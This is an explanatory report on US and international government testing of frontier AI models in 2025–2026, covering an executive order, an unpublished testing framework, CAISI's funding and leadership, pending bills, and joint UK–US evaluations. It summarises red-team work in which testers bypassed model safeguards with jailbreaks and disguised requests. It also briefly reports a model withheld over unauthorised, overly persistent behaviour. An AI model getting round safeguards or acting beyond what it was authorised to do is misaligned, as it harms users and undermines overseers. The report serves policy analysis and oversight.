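President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It created a new category, the "covered frontier model", for models whose hacking ability exceeds a threshold that officials will set through a classified benchmarking process. A model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would fall outside the category, although the centre could still test it under its own agreements.

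Three bodies lead this work: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials. The three must consult several other bodies, including NIST. The order doesn't name the centre or specify which agency will test a model once the government has access.

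The order provides for government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often shortened this to 30 days before release, but the public may get the model later than the partners do. If a company planned to share a model with selected banks and power companies on 1 March 2027, the government could have it from 30 January, and the public might get it weeks after the partners. The order sets no period for a model released directly to the public. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still be within the terms.

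Early access is partly meant to give defenders a head start. The order sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate patches. It also tells officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A government that wants to patch its systems first has good reason to seek early access, whether or not the model proves safe to release.

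An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, secured the shorter period and kept the process voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The final text rules out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

The administration has still intervened in other ways. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* recounts that in June the government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to US citizens, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service says the government required the suspension of a model with advanced hacking abilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. Developers will probably consider that episode when deciding whether to join a voluntary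 scheme.

According to the same briefing, the scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to take part, the definition is too narrow, or the review is too short. The order also provides no new money, and collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would create an attractive target for spies and criminals.

The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, which is also a problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. They do depend on government contracts, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to. The paper also proposes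 that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework with developers. They met the 1 August deadline, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the companies had not seen the details before then, although Semafor reported that the framework would probably resemble evaluations already under way.

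The White House did not plan to publish the AI framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details, and that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. That question became urgent in September, when the White House asked that new models be held back from AISI.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to hand over key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By early December, there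 were no reports that the framework had been published.

There are sound reasons to keep the hacking benchmark secret, since a company could train its model on the tasks and an attacker could learn what the NSA considers hard. These reasons apply much less to the rules on confidentiality, timing and who may take part. A smaller developer that was not at the August meeting can't easily judge whether to join, and outsiders can't tell whether a company that says it followed the framework did so.

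### Money and leadership

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. By the earlier estimate, thoroughly testing six models for hacking ability would use up the entire budget, leaving nothing for salaries. The centre must therefore rely on companies for much of the computing, or run smaller tests.

Partnerships also let the centre do more with its budget. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it built with the centre. The questions have both legitimate and dangerous uses, and the government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly; the best scored roughly 67%. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*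 (2026) quotes Scale's head of policy offering to build more such tests for the government. Scale's business is testing, so it would benefit, but a centre this small will probably need outside help.

The centre lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that observers attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks.

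It had not done so by 8 November. Arvind Raman, who became director of NIST on 30 June, was still running the centre as well. An acting head can keep tests going but is in a weaker position to negotiate with companies or defend the centre's role against the NSA and the White House.

### Has the centre stopped publishing?

Most accounts of the restrictions trace back to Amrith Ramkumar's 9 June Wall Street Journal article, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Citing unnamed sources, it reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the executive order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The centre would keep testing and share its results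 inside the government.

In *CAISI Letter*, the Republican senator Budd (2026) cited the Journal's article when he asked the White House on 26 June to let the centre publish. He argued that the centre's findings had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited the same article in an August letter to the commerce secretary. The letters show that members of both parties took the report seriously, but don't independently confirm it. In its comment to the Journal, the White House neither confirmed nor denied the order to pause.

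ABC News went further in November, reporting that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad. The centre's own news list at NIST shows several items from after the June article:

- the GLM-5.2 assessment in July;
- a joint assessment with the UK institute, also in July;
- an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August;
- recommended practices for handling incidents during training and testing;
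- draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful tasks, open for comment until 22 February 2027.

The pause may have ended early, or it may never have covered Chinese models. The public still lacks the centre's findings from pre-release tests of new American models. The centre published few of these before June as well. Since the 2025 renaming, most of the evaluations it has announced by name have been of Chinese models.

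Khanna also objected in the letter that the centre had stopped publishing findings on censorship and Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. This narrower complaint seems well founded. In its AI Action Plan, the administration itself told the centre to study both and to publish the results as appropriate. The GLM-5.2 report covers capabilities, security and safeguards but has no section on censorship.

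In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website describing the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer.

### Closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office there. Reuters, citing The Information, reported the official explanation that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders should be closer to White House decisions on AI. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre.

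Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department.

Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The reported pause in June gives some grounds for this fear, since one of the officials said to have ordered it would now supervise the centre's leaders. A testing body that reports to the president's staff may also find it hard to publish bad results for a company the president favours, or good results for one in dispute with the government, such as Anthropic.

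Others think that the centre could gain attention and perhaps money. This argument has merit because the centre had little independence to lose. The White House had already removed a director within days, and the executive order had given the main decisions on hacking to other agencies. A finding that reaches Kratsios and Cairncross directly may influence policy more than a careful report from a small office in Commerce.

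The centre's advice could come to count for more inside the government while outsiders see less of it. It would be reassuring if the centre published an unfavourable result about a major American model, or if the administration appointed a permanent director with testing experience. A larger budget alone would be evidence only of the centre's influence.

The Trump administration still relies on voluntary promises. In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact. As of early November the administration had not explained how it would check that they kept to the pact.

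### Bills in Congress

Several proposals in Congress would replace voluntary testing with legal duties. None of them is law.

The older legislative proposals are limited or incomplete. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain AI systems before deployment, but it mainly addresses discrimination. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft, would set rules on transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes what is apparently the same draft as bipartisan and says it would temporarily override some state AI laws.

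Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet* compares three stronger proposals that followed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without setting binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model's release, which the EU's AI Act does not require. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

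These bills will expire if they have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if the next Congress passed it in its first month, those measures would not apply until the summer of 2028.

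## What have governments' joint tests found, and did companies act on them?

The British and American institutes have published at least three joint assessments of AI models. Two covered American models in late 2024, and a third covered a Chinese model in July 2026. None is known to have affected a release. But other work with the same institutes in 2025 led OpenAI and Anthropic to fix weaknesses in their products, in one case within a working day.

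### The joint tests of 2024

In April 2024 US AISI and UK AISI agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. They started with Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and later tested OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same subjects except safeguards, possibly because the institutes received a version of o1 without all the protections planned for the public product.

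In the joint tests, each institute ran its own tasks, but the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. The table compares each model with the best of the older models tested alongside it.

| Test | Institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | UK | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
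| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the machine-learning test, 100% means the largest improvement that people had achieved. The other figures are shares of tasks solved.

Neither model was a large advance over older ones. Claude solved 13 of the 40 public hacking challenges, one fewer than the best older model. OpenAI's o1 solved 18, including three cryptography problems that no other model solved. For the British hacking tasks, the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives o1 a score of 46%, but the summary gives 36%. The lower figure may be a copying error, since Claude had scored 36% a month earlier.

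The o1 results probably understate the model's ability. o1 often failed to use its tools correctly, so staff adjusted the instructions, ran all the tests, fixed more faults and ran them again. The American testers also stopped each hacking attempt after 100 messages, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns in its 2026 study.

The most worrying finding was that publicly available jailbreaks got past Claude's safeguards in most cases in the American tests, and that the British testers could also get past them routinely. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release, but their summary doesn't mention any change Anthropic made in response.

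The published documents also reveal little about the decision to release either model. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI tell readers not to treat the results as a sign that a system is "safe or appropriate for release". Anthropic's model card for Claude mentions the joint testing in one sentence. The institutes published their findings four weeks after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's, so no one outside the companies and governments could use them before the models came out.

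### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights, an irreversible step, by 27 July. The two institutes published their third joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July, before that step.

The institutes don't explain how they got access. The weights were not yet public, so the institutes presumably used a hosted version, and they say the hosting setup limited them to a selection of tests. Running tests on someone else's servers may also reveal an evaluator's private tasks to the operator, though the institutes don't give this as a reason for limiting their tests.

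Kimi K3 was clearly weaker at hacking than the leading American models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test based on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, and never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models.

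Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and averaged 11 steps in the network attack. Six days earlier, the American centre had published an ExploitBench score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2, so a difference of two or three points between models on this test may mean little. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 on the test was eight points.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from about 0.3% to 45%. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody gave it access. AISI had concluded much the same about Mythos Preview in April.

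The institutes tested the American models with their filters off, while Kimi K3 attempted attacks despite its safeguards. A criminal using the public versions might therefore have got more help from Kimi K3 than from a more capable American model.

Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed, and there is no public sign that the assessment affected the company's decision to do so. AISI had planned fuller tests once it could download the model, but its blog listed no results from those tests by late October.

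### What companies repaired

The best evidence that government testing changes products comes from two company accounts published on 12 September 2025. Both describe work with the UK and US institutes over the previous months.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the fastest known repair. The American centre found that two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that does tasks on a computer, could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the centre reporting them. The centre had early access to the product but appears to have found the flaws after its release, so customers may already have been exposed.

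AISI's work with OpenAI took longer. From May 2025 its specialists looked for ways round the safeguards against biological misuse, and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again.

The testing produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing the product's code, correcting how it enforced its policies, and retraining some of its filters. It also closed gaps that had let harmful material pass without triggering a check. OpenAI does not say how long the fixes took or claim to have fixed every weakness.

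According to OpenAI, AISI judged the full set of safeguards substantially stronger by the end of the test. Finding a universal jailbreak by then required sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found one. AISI could continue because OpenAI had turned off account bans for the test and let the testers read its monitoring models' reasoning.

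Anthropic made a more fundamental change. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes found ways to disguise harmful requests so that the company's filters missed them. Anthropic patched some weaknesses and improved the filters' ability to detect others. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, which should last longer than a patch for a single prompt. It was still working on the latest jailbreak when it published the account, which gives no repair times.

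The institutes tested several versions of these filters before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, so at least some of the repairs could have been in place at launch. But Anthropic also counts weaknesses found after release and doesn't separate them from those found before.

Both companies had an interest in presenting the work as a success, and neither published measurements from before and after the repairs. NIST, which has a similar interest, credits the American centre's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements". All the parties agree that the tests led to real changes.

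Nearly all the documented changes concern safeguards and product security, partly because a company can fix a jailbreak or a software flaw. When a model scores high on a hacking test, engineers have no specific flaw to fix, and the company has to decide whether to restrict the model, add protections or release it anyway. Outsiders find it much harder to see whether a test influenced that decision.

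### Has a government test delayed a release?

No public evidence shows that a test result from either institute has stopped or delayed a release. The closest case is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back in June 2026 at the US government's request.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the request as the government's first of this kind to an American company before a launch. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. An unnamed source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos.

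On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 government-approved companies access to GPT-5.6. OpenAI said the government supported a wider launch unless further testing raised concerns (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). On 8 July, Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the wider launch was due the next day.

The government therefore delayed the full launch of GPT‑5.6 by about two weeks, partly to allow more testing. Nobody has said that a test had found a fault before the delay, or that the extra testing led to any change. Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied with the request but warned against making this level of government access a permanent standard.

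The restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 earlier that month were harsher, but the government imposed them after release. According to Techzine, it acted over a reported jailbreak when the models had been available for only a few days. The published accounts do not link that jailbreak to tests by either institute. By 27 June the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5, but Fable 5 was still offline. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. Anthropic had objected that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases.

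Two later delays seem to have been the companies' own decisions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its researchers were worried about the model's unauthorised behaviour. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks. On 30 November, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted time to develop new protections and might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

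Some companies may have changed a launch date after a poor result without the public knowing, since they have little reason to announce it and the institutes keep much of their work confidential. Test results may have led developers to hold back the unreleased models that NIST mentioned in May, or the models may have been unfinished.

### The international network

Britain and the United States also work with other countries through a network set up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

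The network held joint testing exercises in San Francisco in November 2024 and Paris in February 2025. It published the results of a third in July 2025, when members met in Vancouver. That exercise tested agents for cybersecurity problems and for fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the agent tests for the cybersecurity part of the third joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). This gave the Office some practical experience of testing agents a year before it gained its enforcement powers. But the exercise mainly aimed to improve testing methods, since small changes in a test's design can greatly alter the result. None of the three joint exercises is known to have checked a new model before release.

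Members have disagreed about the network's name and direction. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) reports that members discussed renaming the network after Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names, but some objected. In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator.

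In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators and covers choosing tests, getting models to show their full ability, keeping records and making results comparable. Members plan to agree next on practices for testing AI agents.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also summarises papers that members wrote around the meeting. In one, France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. The joint reports of 2024 show why this advice is useful, because they contain many scores but do not specify what score would have given Anthropic or OpenAI a reason to delay release.

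### What gets in the way of sharing

Some findings are too dangerous to publish. In 2024 the British institute withheld its biology results for both Claude and o1, so the public saw only the American institute's biology results. In a paper for the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold weapons-related test data, hacking tasks and details of jailbreaks, because people could misuse them and future models could learn the answers. This is sensible, but a government that receives only a score and a description of the method can't repeat the test.

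A former State Department official writes in Just Security that the American centre tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the government did not release the results for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. By then, potential users had probably made up their minds about the model.

Company confidentiality is a separate problem. Anthropic gave the two institutes unprotected models, descriptions of its safeguards and lists of known weaknesses. If an institute passed this material to another country without permission, it could lose the company's trust, and a leak could help attackers. Companies would probably worry most about the AI Office receiving it, because the office could use evidence of a weakness to start enforcement against them.

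The members of the network also have different jobs. The AI Office is a regulator, while NIST (2026) says the American centre will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". Members can still agree on how to run a test, but these roles make it harder to share what the test found.

Even close partners can lose access. In September, the White House asked for new models to be held back from AISI. Kelly reported that one official justified the request by pointing out that "they're American companies". *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic offered it only to selected American organisations. That limit alone therefore doesn't explain why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1.

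Finally, the institutes may disagree on what counts as a failure. In their 2024 report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI noted that judging whether a request is harmful is often subjective, and that companies' rules on acceptable use differ between countries, including Britain and the United States. One institute could therefore record a jailbreak where another, reading the same transcript, saw an acceptable answer.
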